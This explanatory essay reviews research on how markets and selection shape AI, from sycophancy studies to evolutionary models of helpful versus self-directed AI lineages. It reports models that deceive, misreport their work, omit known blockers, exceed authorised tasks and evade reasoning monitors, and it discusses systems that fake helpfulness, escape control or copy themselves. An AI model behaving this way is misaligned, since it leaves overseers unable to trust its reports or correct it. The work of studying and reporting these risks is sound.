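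For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two versions of a message. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories, who each chose a version and explained why. El and Zou then trained the first model on the version that most of the audience preferred. In a variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They tested the trained model against the original on 1,024 new items in each market and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or harmful content.

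With the audience's comments included in training, the results were:

| Market | Model | Contests won against untrained self | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
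| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

False content became more common in every case except Llama's social media posts, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78, and one sales pitch invented a silicone watch case. El and Zou also found more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and more encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts.

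The paper's headline percentages make the effect sound bigger than it is. The 14 per cent rise in misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 4.9 per cent gain in votes for one trained model, Llama, with a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation from another, Qwen.

Some of the results also depend on how the simulated audience is described. When El and Zou used only age, sex, income and similar facts, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 per cent on average and populism in elections by 19 per cent, but disinformation in elections did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. There is stronger evidence for the gains in persuasiveness. Real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, which is very close to the simulated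 result.

The simulated voters picked the statement they liked better and had no way to check it against the candidate's record. If false claims helped win them over, their choices selected for falsehood even though no one had asked for it, as with the lying negotiators. But El and Zou compared trained models with untrained ones, so their results don't show that the false claims themselves won votes. Qwen misrepresented more products after training but gained almost no sales, which suggests that some of the dishonesty was a side effect.

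El and Zou acknowledge that real audiences can sometimes check claims and punish made-up ones. Developers can also restrict what customers train models to do. OpenAI's service rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, but they found no comparable barrier for sales or social media.

### Whether users prefer flattery

Experiments with users suggest that people like flattering AI, though perhaps only up to a point. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time, although readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong.

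The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. People who talked to a flattering version rated its answers 9 per cent higher than those who talked to a critical version, and rated themselves 13 per cent more likely to use the chatbot again. They were also 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship with the other person in the conflict. However, the researchers had told the critical version to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so the experiment compared flattery with condemnation, which few people would like.

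*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a fairer comparison. Five hundred people talked briefly with a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, without knowing which was which, and then picked one to continue with. They picked the flattering chatbot 54.6 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. People who picked it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Some of them may have wanted warmth more than agreement, since the researchers had removed affirming language from the neutral chatbot's replies.

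In another part of the research, people discussed personal problems with a chatbot over three weeks. Those with the flattering version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with other people. Someone choosing a chatbot after three short exchanges could not notice this downside.

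Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared the ordinary GPT-5.4-mini with three versions instructed to put accuracy first, flatter mildly or flatter strongly. In a test where each version was repeatedly pressed to accept a wrong answer, accuracy was 81.9 per cent for the accuracy-first version, 59.6 per cent for the ordinary one and 8.7 per cent for the strongly flattering one. The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of these versions, and 198 others use one for feedback on emails they had written.

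People found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But they didn't rate either flattering version higher than the ordinary model, and their finished emails were about equally good whichever version they used. With roughly 50 people per version, each study could easily have missed small differences. Still, the results suggest that users penalize a model for disagreeing with them more than they reward it for extra praise. If so, their ratings would discourage developers from removing existing flattery but give them little reason to add more.

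### Consumers, mates and armies

In March 2026, Tyler Cowen argued in Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* that buyers are a fairly benign source of selection pressure on AI. He compared them with women who prefer "cads", men who sleep around. Such men are bad for the women, but the women's sons may also sleep around and have many children, so the preference can survive in the gene pool.

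A buyer of AI has no genes at stake. If a model pleases her, she will probably buy the next one from the same company, which then has more money to make similar models. Cowen expects this to favour both useful and sycophantic models, but he sees no incentive comparable to the one that keeps cads around.

He is right that the inheritance works differently. But even when genes aren't involved, buyers can keep choosing something that feels good at the time and harms them later. For example, the participants in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues wanted to return to a chatbot that had made them less willing to mend a quarrel.

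Cowen worries most about military buyers, who will fund models that are good at killing. He thinks armies also value extreme obedience, so he expects the danger to come from evil or badly mistaken people giving the orders rather than from the AI's own tendencies. A large consumer market might be a useful counterweight to military demand. He leaves open whether the models that banks buy will be more like consumer models or military ones.

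Armies may want obedient AI systems but still fail to select for them. If commanders judge systems mainly by the missions they complete, a system that exceeds its orders when nobody is watching could look better than one that stops to ask. OpenAI faced a civilian version of this problem in 2026.

### A shelved model and a loosened pledge

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable successor to its leading model, in October 2026, but shelved the release on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that, in internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model had become more persistent when tasks got difficult,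 and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

Here a developer selected against a capable system, on the same day that its main rival, Anthropic, launched a new model. The decision may also have made commercial sense. Unlike a lying negotiator, an agent that ignores its limits can harm the customer who bought it, so customers have a reason to care. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had advertised the earlier model as the company's "most aligned", meaning the best at following what people intend. In one of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, did so 48 per cent of the time.

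Buyers can't easily judge how reliable a company's claims about its model's restraint are. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order, so a customer who had seen only that result might pay for a more restrained model and not get one.

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

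This condition is reasonable in that a company that stops alone may lose its customers to less careful rivals, as British sugar planters lost ground to Cuba and Brazil. But it removes the duty to pause when the race is closest. If two companies were level and both adopted it, neither would have to stop, even if both thought their next model was dangerous. Like the two grocers, they would need an agreement that bound them both. By September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were publicly calling for slower development.

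OpenAI gave up much less than Anthropic might have by keeping its old pledge, so the two decisions don't show that OpenAI is more willing to make sacrifices. OpenAI gave up one release. It still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and it kept the shelved model's underlying system for further training. Anthropic's pledge could have required it to stop for as long as its safeguards fell short, however far its competitors moved ahead.

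OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after shelving the earlier version. The release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems after a series of security incidents, and had recently resumed it after cutting off the models' internet access. The new model costs developers 20 per cent less than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

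The blogger Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the safety findings that OpenAI published with the release. GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a page headed "Blocker Deception". Leaving out obstacles resembles one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. Without figures for GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI had mostly fixed the fault or had become more willing to accept it.

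GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi infers that such tests will become more misleading. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave worse outside it, but managers deciding whether to release a model need tests that predict how it will behave in use.

### What people would choose on reflection

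An international survey cited by Naveed and Fain found that people mention truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they want from AI. But participants in Naveed and Fain's own study gave the most truthful version of the AI the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction.

Both the survey answers and the ratings may reflect people's real values. Somebody who has just quarrelled with a friend may reasonably want comfort, and most people who chose the flattering chatbot didn't claim its advice was better. But they chose without knowing how three weeks of flattery might affect them. OpenAI's managers also based their decision on users' first impressions, and reversed it within days of seeing how the model behaved.

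Thumbs-up buttons and short trials record only what pleased people at the time, so a model trained on those records can't learn what they would have preferred after seeing the results. Offering users a choice of styles doesn't solve this problem, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that most people given the choice picked flattery. They suggest testing whether people choose differently after a warning about longer-term effects. Researchers could also ask people again after several weeks of use. They could also ask which version people would want everyone to have, as Bursztyn and colleagues did with TikTok.

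## When human support can select for helpful AI

Users who reward flattery get more of it. But if people could tell which AI systems really helped them and supported only those, helpful systems might spread even though helping uses up resources that rivals spend on growth. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao, who study finance at MIT, worked out the conditions under which this would happen, using the kind of formal model that Cowen had found missing from Hendrycks's argument.

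### Helping as insurance

The model's population consists of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power running a copy of an AI system. Instances from the same model family or training recipe form a lineage. In each generation (three months to a year), an instance earns resources such as revenue. A helpful instance spends a share *c* of its resources on a service to people, such as public health, and the rest on making new instances. A self-directed instance spends all of its resources on making new instances. Each lineage passes on a fixed probability *f* of helping, so *f* is also the share of its instances that help in any generation. Lo and Zhao call helpful behaviour "aligned".

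A shock hits the whole lineage with probability *p*. Its instances share software and data centres, so a single fault, power shortage or shutdown order can stop them all at once. People then restore each helpful instance with probability *s* and each self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. The targeting accuracy, *s*, is 1 if people never confuse the two kinds and ½ if they restore instances at random. The gap between the two probabilities is *r* = 2*s* − 1. In normal generations people may also reward instances with the same accuracy, and each reward is worth a fraction *B* of an instance's usual output. A lineage may also be able to restore some instances without human help.

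An example shows why selection might favour help that uses the helper's resources. Suppose helping uses 5 per cent of an instance's resources, targeting is perfect, and people give no rewards. Four lineages start equal and go through 49 normal generations, then a shock, after which each restored instance leaves one successor. The table compares their sizes with that of a self-directed lineage just before the shock.

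| Share of instances that help | Size before the shock | Size after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| 40% | 0.37 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The self-directed lineage is far ahead until the shock, then disappears because nobody restores it. The lineage in which 40 per cent of instances help ends up almost twice as large as the one in which all of them do. Helping protects a lineage against the shock but slows its growth, so a lineage can help too little or too much.

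We can find the best amount exactly. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so what counts in the long run is the average logarithm of growth. In this example, the part of it that depends on *f* is

*p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *cf*)

The first term rises with *f* because helpers survive shocks, and the second falls because helping uses resources. The sum is largest when *f* = *p*/*c*. With one shock every 50 generations on average, *p* is 0.02, so if *c* is 0.05, the best share is 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.40.

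### How much help selection favours

If people restore and reward AI instances at random, selection favours those that give no help, because helpers and non-helpers get the same support but only helpers spend resources on helping. This remains true even if the help makes humanity richer and better able to support AI, because all lineages share that benefit, including those that contributed nothing.

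At the other extreme, selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps whenever

*rB* ≥ *c*

because the extra reward that helpers receive then covers the cost of helping. Lo and Zhao compare this to the rule for kinship, *r* × *B* > *C*. In their model accurate targeting does the work that relatedness does in a family.

When rewards are too small to cover the cost, or there are none, selection can still favour some help as insurance. Without rewards, the share it favours is

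*f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*a*/*r*

where *a* is the lineage's ability to restore itself, as a fraction of people's ability to restore it. If the result is negative, the share is zero, and if it is above 1, the share is 1. The first term is the value of help as a hedge against shocks. The second, leakage, is there because people mistakenly restore some self-directed instances, which then get the protection without paying for it. The third, substitution, is there because a lineage that can restore itself needs less protection from people.

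Putting *p* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.05 into the formula gives these results:

| Targeting accuracy (*s*) | Self-restoration (*a*) | Share that helps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | about 0.32 or more | 0 |

Here, a lineage can stop helping people while it still depends on them, once it can do about a third of what they do for it after a shock. Poorly targeted support has the same effect. Even if the lineage can't restore itself at all, selection favours helping only if people target their support correctly more than about 78 per cent of the time.

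This is selection by choice, by the earlier test of imagining that people stopped caring about a variant. If people no longer cared which systems helped them, they would direct their support at random and help would die out. But people must also correctly identify which systems help them, as well as sincerely care.

Rewards in normal times are much more powerful than rescue after a disaster. With *s* at 0.95 and no self-restoration, a reward worth 2 per cent of an instance's output raises the share of instances that help from 0.35 to 0.57, and a reward of about 3.4 per cent raises it to 1. A shock every fifty generations means that something wipes out every unrestored copy of a system once every 12 to 50 years, and nobody knows how often that will happen. Payments and investment are therefore the more promising way to favour helpful AI, provided people pay for help rather than for whatever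 pleases them at the time.

### When AI needs people less

A lineage can improve its ability to restore itself by investing in it. In the example, helping people uses 5 per cent of output and brings 0.9 of an extra restored instance after a shock. If each restoration is worth one successor, that is 18 units of protection per unit of output. Lo and Zhao find that once spending on backup systems gives more protection than this per unit, selection switches completely from helping people to self-protection. The switch is abrupt because both are forms of insurance, and the lineage does best with whichever gives more protection per unit spent.

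Self-restoration can also become relatively more important without any new technology. Suppose people have a fixed amount of time and equipment for restoring AI, and a lineage starts with 2 per cent of their capacity. If the number of instances grows sixteenfold and the lineage's capacity grows with it, that share rises to 32 per cent, while each instance can expect only a sixteenth as much human help. Selection then no longer favours helping people, even though people are just as careful about which AIs they restore. This wouldn't apply to a repair that works for every instance at once, such as a software patch.

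### Who does the checking

Someone has to find out which AI systems help, and that takes effort. Suppose some people check before they support a system, while others support systems at random. If helpful AI benefits everyone equally, those who don't check get the same benefit without the effort. Economists call such a benefit a public good. Each person does better by leaving the checking to others.

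Lo and Zhao treat checkers and non-checkers as inherited types. Checkers have slightly fewer descendants, so their share of the population shrinks. In the example without self-restoration, if checkers are right 95 per cent of the time and everyone else is right half the time, selection favours AI systems that don't help once fewer than about 61 per cent of people check. Selection among humans can therefore remove the checking that made AI helpful.

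The logic is sound, but births and deaths would take a very long time to reduce the share of people who check. If 90 per cent of people check at first, and checking lowers their growth by 1 per cent a generation, that share would take about 174 human generations, or more than 4,000 years, to fall to 61 per cent. People can stop checking much faster if they notice that their neighbours don't bother. The main danger is probably this kind of imitation and adaptation, which the model leaves out.

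Checking can survive if the people who do it keep some of the benefit. A firm that tests an AI accountant before hiring it avoids errors in its own books. It has less reason to test whether its AI negotiator lies to other firms. Even with a private benefit, checking spreads in the model only if enough people already do it, since checkers gain nothing unless AI systems are already helpful. A tax-funded inspectorate could avoid this problem by making everyone pay for checking, as the village fine made both grocers close. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions and collective decisions could change their result.

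### How much help people need

A system may help just enough to earn people's support and still do more harm than good. Lo and Zhao describe the effect of AI on the human population with a simple equation:

human growth = growth without AI + exposure × [*f* × benefit − (1 − *f*) × harm]

Exposure rises as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If it can rise without limit, the sign of the bracket eventually determines whether the human population grows or shrinks. The population keeps growing only if *f* exceeds harm ÷ (benefit + harm). If a self-directed instance does as much harm as a helpful one does good, more than half of all instances must help. Even the share of 0.40, which assumed perfect targeting, is then too low. If a helpful instance does twice as much good as a self-directed one does harm, the threshold drops to a third. The share of 0.35 is then just enough, but 0.13 is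 far too low.

When the share is too low, the outcome depends on whether AI needs people. If AI can't restore itself at all, the human population never dies out in the model. As people become fewer, they can repair less, so the next shock hits AI harder and the human population recovers. If AI can restore itself and grow faster than humanity without human help, the human population can fall towards zero.

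Luck also matters. In one set of 1,000 simulations that differed only in the timing of shocks, a growing human population could give more support after shocks, which made helping more worthwhile. The share of helpful instances passed the necessary level within ten human generations in 52 per cent of the simulations. In one of these, five shocks struck AI in the first human generation, whereas in a run that fell short there was only one shock, and AI became abundant before people could support enough helpful systems.

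### Control that ends

At present, people can also stop an AI system from spreading by refusing to release it or give it computing power. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that reduces the number of successors a system leaves if its controllers judge it self-directed. In their model, a system can get around the penalty by spending resources either on looking helpful or on spreading through channels that nobody controls.

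In their example, helping reduces a system's output by 10 per cent, only looking helpful reduces it by 15 per cent, and escaping control reduces it by 20 per cent. Controllers misjudge one system in ten. Systems that really help do best only if the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. Below that range, self-directed systems do best even after accepting the penalty. Above it, systems that only look helpful do best, because controllers sometimes punish real helpers by mistake and never catch a good imitation. Making punishment harsher without making it more accurate can therefore select for deception.

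Suppose control works and 99 per cent of systems are really helpful when it ends. If people then support systems at random, helping earns no extra support, and helpful systems reproduce 5 per cent less than others each AI generation. Ignoring shocks, the odds that a system is helpful therefore fall by 5 per cent each AI generation. After 50 AI generations, roughly one human generation, the odds are less than 8 per cent of their starting value. The helpful share falls from 99 per cent to 88 per cent in one human generation and to 37 per cent in two.

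Helpful behaviour can also decline so slowly that people judging by the early years would think the problem was solved. In simulations where people continued to target their support fairly well after control ended, the share of behaviour that was helpful still averaged at least 87 per cent over the first human generation. In one of these simulations, that share was falling towards 20 per cent, below the one-third that people needed.

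Control could have a more lasting effect if it removed every self-directed variant. Selection can't spread a variant that no longer exists, so the AI population would settle on the least helpful variant that remained. But a single mistake in training could bring self-direction back, and it would then spread again.

### How far to trust the model

In the model, each lineage has a fixed tendency to help, so the population changes only as some lineages outgrow others. In Price equation terms, the model has a covariance term but no transmission term. Real developers, such as OpenAI, retrain their systems, so they don't have to wait for a bad lineage to die out. Retraining could make outcomes better or worse than the model implies, depending on what developers are trying to achieve.

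The insurance idea also depends on a lineage being able to have some instances help while others do not. But copies of one system may well all act alike. Lo and Zhao examine this case in an appendix and find that selection then favours either full help or none. With the values used above and *s* at 0.95, full help wins only if the lineage's ability to restore itself is below about 3 per cent of people's ability to restore it. When instances act independently, some help survives up to 32 per cent. Even the rough size of the threshold therefore depends on whether copies are assumed to act alike.

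The equation for human growth is even cruder. It assumes that helpful instances raise population growth and self-directed ones lower it, without deriving these benefits and harms from food, health or income. It would therefore count people as harmed if they chose smaller families because their lives had improved. The equation makes sense for AI that deprives people of land or power, but it is a poor measure of whether AI gives them what they want.

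Nobody has estimated the parameters from data, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they considered illustrative. With no rewards and no self-restoration, selection favoured enough help for people in 2.4 per cent of draws. Adding a reward of 20 per cent raised this to 36.4 per cent. With no rewards but more favourable ranges for four of the parameters, it rose to 99.7 per cent. These percentages mostly reflect the chosen ranges, and Lo and Zhao rightly warn that they are not probabilities of human survival.

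Their central result is much more certain than any of these numbers. Help that puts the helper at a disadvantage can survive competition only if the helper gets something back that its rivals don't. This holds for a wide range of organisms and doesn't depend on the details of AI.

### Whether institutions serve people because they need them

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a related verbal argument about whole societies. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought. The systems tend to break down if they neglect the people who provide it. It is hard to see how much this need matters because no society has ever done without human work and thought.

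In the United States, for instance, workers have received about 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and their spending determines much of what firms produce. If AI did the work, that income would go elsewhere, and firms would have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would likewise have less reason to provide schools or let its citizens vote. Garfinkel's worry about democracy and automation is part of this larger argument.

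The argument also covers values. Kulveit and colleagues think very harmful customs used to be self-limiting because the communities that practised them lost out to others. An ideology that AI systems could create and spread by themselves would not need healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give an early, only slightly harmful example of machines helping to reproduce a cultural variant. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot produced a moody, sometimes hostile character called Sydney. News stories and posts about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and people found that a few lines of text could bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company.

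All this could happen without any AI system seeking power. Managers who keep people in charge would lose to those who don't, and firms that profit from automation would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that people could permanently lose the ability to direct their own societies, and perhaps to feed themselves.

One weakness is that those in charge can need people's work without serving them. Caribbean planters depended completely on enslaved workers and gave them almost nothing they wanted. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that societies which needed people have done terrible things to them, and claim only that the need limits how badly people are treated. Evidently, that limit can still allow extreme mistreatment when those in charge can use force.

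The model by Lo and Zhao helps explain when dependence works in people's favour. A government that educates its citizens gets much of the benefit back in taxes, because most of them stay in the country. A company whose AI improves public health gets little of the benefit back, because healthier people can buy from its competitors. States may therefore have had a stronger reason to look after their citizens than AI companies have to look after the public, even if both depend on people equally.

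Lo and Zhao also model one way people might give up control without deciding to. Suppose people who can manage without AI have 30 per cent fewer children in normal times, but are the only ones to have any when AI fails. If it fails in 6 per cent of human generations, selection favours independence in 20 per cent of people (6 ÷ 30). That may be too few to run society while they shut down a harmful system. The more reliable AI becomes, the fewer people keep the skills to do without it. The figures are artificial, but firms already face the same choice when they decide whether to keep staff who can do a job by hand.

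*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios for assuming that AI continues to improve without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption needs defending, because AI development depends on chip factories, power stations, investors and political permission, and a society in which most people were losing their incomes might not keep supplying them. A financial crash or a ban could stop the process while people were still needed. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that incidents can interrupt development, at least briefly.

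This makes the outcome less certain but doesn't rule it out. An interruption helps people only if they use it to change the incentives, and firms that had already replaced their staff might not take them back. Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that people would act in time, since the governments that had to act would face the same economic pressures. The objection is strongest against the idea that disempowerment would be steady and hard to notice, because mass unemployment is neither.

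### A new kind of organism, or a rival

The biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that humans and AI could become a single evolutionary individual. Bownds (2025) sets out the opening of their argument in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* Complex cells, including ours, arose from a merger of this kind, when two kinds of microbe joined, and they now survive and reproduce as a unit. Rainey and Hochberg imagine a global AI system so involved in advising people and running institutions that selection begins to act on humans and AI together. Bownds takes this to mean that competition between cultures would become competition between hybrids of culture and AI.

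For selection to act on such combinations, they have to pass on their characteristics together. In an earlier paper, *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) proposed a simple way to do this, in which parents' AI devices pass their algorithms on to their children's devices. That would solve the problem of shared benefits in Lo and Zhao's model. An AI that helped its family thrive would leave more copies because the family had more children, and rival systems in other families would gain nothing.

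AI companies, however, let children use the same chatbot as everyone else, whatever their parents used, and may replace it dozens of times before the children grow up and have their own. Selection among versions and companies would probably overwhelm selection among families. Even a successful merger of humans and AI might not be good for the people in it, since selection would favour whatever helped the combination to spread. The press service idw quotes the observation that many of life's great transitions "involved a loss of autonomy". Cells, for example, lost autonomy when they became parts of animals' bodies. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the outcome will depend on how societies govern AI.

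Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry expect rivalry more than merger. Their paper concerns "evolvable AI", meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In the abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry and Friederich draw a similar distinction between domesticated and feral AI. Boudry thought Müller and his colleagues had overstated how near uncontrolled evolution was.

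*Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) answered that breeding can go wrong even while people remain in control. Breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour easily miss rare disasters. Suppose a system fails catastrophically once in 100,000 uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but if people use the system a million times a day, it will fail about ten times daily. In Lo and Zhao's terms, people's targeting could be very accurate for everyday help, and they could still support systems that occasionally do enormous harm.

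Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They think this ability could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin, though they don't claim that evolution produced it. It would also help a lineage restore itself, which in Lo and Zhao's model quickly removes the reason to help people. A system that can copy itself in a laboratory is still far from forming a lineage that can pay for its electricity and replace its broken hardware.

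The three researchers want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and, in the words of the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, "absolute and complete". Such control would prevent the decline Lo and Zhao expect when control ends, but only if it were permanent. It would also give whoever held it enormous power and require rival states to agree.

Rana and Singh (2026) make a more modest proposal in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*. They find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it. They suggest assessing how capable a system is of evolving before deciding how tightly to control it. One useful measure would be how much of its capacity a system could recover after a shutdown without help.

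## Whether advanced agents could keep their values under competition

An AI system that can recover from a shutdown without help might also design its own successor. It would then make the choices about values that developers make now, and a far-sighted system would presumably try to build successors that share its values. If all such systems succeeded, competition would no longer affect which values agents hold, a state called decoupling.

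Values could become decoupled from competition in two ways. One AI system might improve itself so fast that it takes control of everything and then keeps its goals fixed. Or many systems might share the economy, each handing over to a successor with exactly the same values, so that the values present at the start determine the future. If instead no system can pass on its values perfectly, values keep changing, partly by chance and partly because some do better in competition than others.

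### Copying a rival's strategy

The argument for decoupling starts from the fact that competition rewards what agents do, whatever their reasons. Suppose one AI system wants to fill the world with paper clips and another wants people to flourish. Both need energy, computers and allies before they can pursue those goals. The second system can get them the same way the first does, then pursue its own aims once the contest is over. Similarly, an agent that loves leisure can see that resting now would be ruinous, work as hard as its rivals, and rest later.

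Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a version of this idea for people competing with unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims people do not share. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of people has a comparable strategy that would gain them about as much "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence that its holder can later use for almost any purpose.

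The name "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory and doesn't imply theft. In noughts and crosses, for example, the second player can't have a winning strategy. If he did, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy, since an extra mark never hurts. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible.

The assumption would be reassuring if true. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. We can divide the people into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group can do as well as the AI, people should expect to keep about 99 per cent of the influence over the future.

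Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, and he discussed ways it could fail. The most obvious is that alignment may be too hard, leaving people without an AI they can trust to carry out the copied strategy. People may also care less about the distant future than an unaligned AI does. Christiano thought this might give the AI only a one-time advantage. If people in the example used half their resources for the present and competed with the rest, they would still have about 98 per cent of the resources being used to compete. He later added that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed like a good idea at the time.

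Other exceptions arise because some values put an agent at a disadvantage. Someone who refuses to lie can't copy a strategy that depends on lying. People have fragile bodies to protect, while an agent built to make paper clips may have nothing comparable. An agent that checks whether its plans are cruel also takes longer to act than one that doesn't.

In the comments on Christiano's post, the programmer Wei Dai objected that people may not understand an unaligned AI's strategy well enough to copy it. An AI that defers to its user's mistaken preferences would then do worse than one that plans freely. Christiano replied that the user doesn't have to choose the strategy. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, she could tell it to make money and ensure that she stays in control of it. This is a good reply if she can trust an AI whose plans she can't follow. She has to check its values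 to know whether she can, and an AI that builds a successor has the same problem.

### Successors with different values

An agent that puts off pursuing its values has to make sure that whoever eventually spends the resources still holds those values. Some people already give to charity while young because they fear losing the wish to give, and some religious people avoid learning things that might weaken their faith. These precautions can make it harder to gain wealth or knowledge.

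Agents that care less about what their successors value can skip such precautions. They can copy themselves widely and try new designs before anyone knows how those designs will behave. Similarly, Britain lost its American colonies, but the country they founded spread the English language and much of English law. An empire that had refused to found any colony it couldn't control would probably have had less influence.

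This argument often uses the concept of an autopoietic agent, which is an agent whose actions increase the expected number and influence of agents like itself. An AI that makes paper clips or a religious community with large families could be autopoietic, whatever its motives. Autopoietic agents therefore gain influence by definition, much as the fittest survive by definition. The informative claim is that carelessness about successors' values helps an agent to be autopoietic.

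If an agent makes successors so carelessly that they are nothing like it, it has not increased the number of agents like itself. But checking successors uses resources that could go into making more of them. Competition should therefore favour some intermediate degree of care, which might be well short of perfect. In that case values would keep changing, and selection would keep acting on the variants.

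### Two lineages

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A careful lineage and a careless lineage of AI systems start with equal resources. In each generation, the careful lineage uses 5 per cent of its resources to check that its successors share its values, and they always do. The careless lineage puts that 5 per cent into growth. But in each generation, a fixed share of the resources that still serve its founder's values passes to successors with different values. Those successors don't check either.

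After *n* generations, the careful lineage has 0.95ⁿ times the resources of the careless one. The table gives shares of all resources. For the careless lineage, it shows the share held by successors that still have the founder's values, at two rates of value change. Successors with changed values hold the rest.

| Generations | Careful lineage | Careless founder's values, 1% change | Careless founder's values, 10% change |
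|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44% | 54% | 33% |
| 20 | 26% | 60% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 36% | 0.003% |

If the contest lasts five generations, the careful lineage loses little and can then devote 44 per cent of all resources to its values, but if it lasts a hundred, the lineage is left with almost no resources.

Whether a founder benefits from checking depends on the rate at which values change. At 1 per cent, even a founder who cares only about its own values does better by not checking, because it loses fewer resources to changed values than checking would use. At 10 per cent, checking leaves over 200 times as many resources serving the founder's values after a hundred generations as not checking does. But by then more than 99 per cent of all resources belong to successors whose values neither founder chose, so a founder can do best for its values by checking and still lose the competition for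 resources.

This would hold whether the careful lineage's goal was human welfare or paper clips. Continued competition would therefore make it harder to build an AI that serves people forever, but it would also work against an AI fixed on an arbitrary goal.

The result depends on the careful lineage having to use resources for checking in every generation. If it could instead give up resources only once, even half of them, it would keep a third of the total however long the competition lasted. If it gives up 5 per cent every generation, its share falls below a third after 14 generations.

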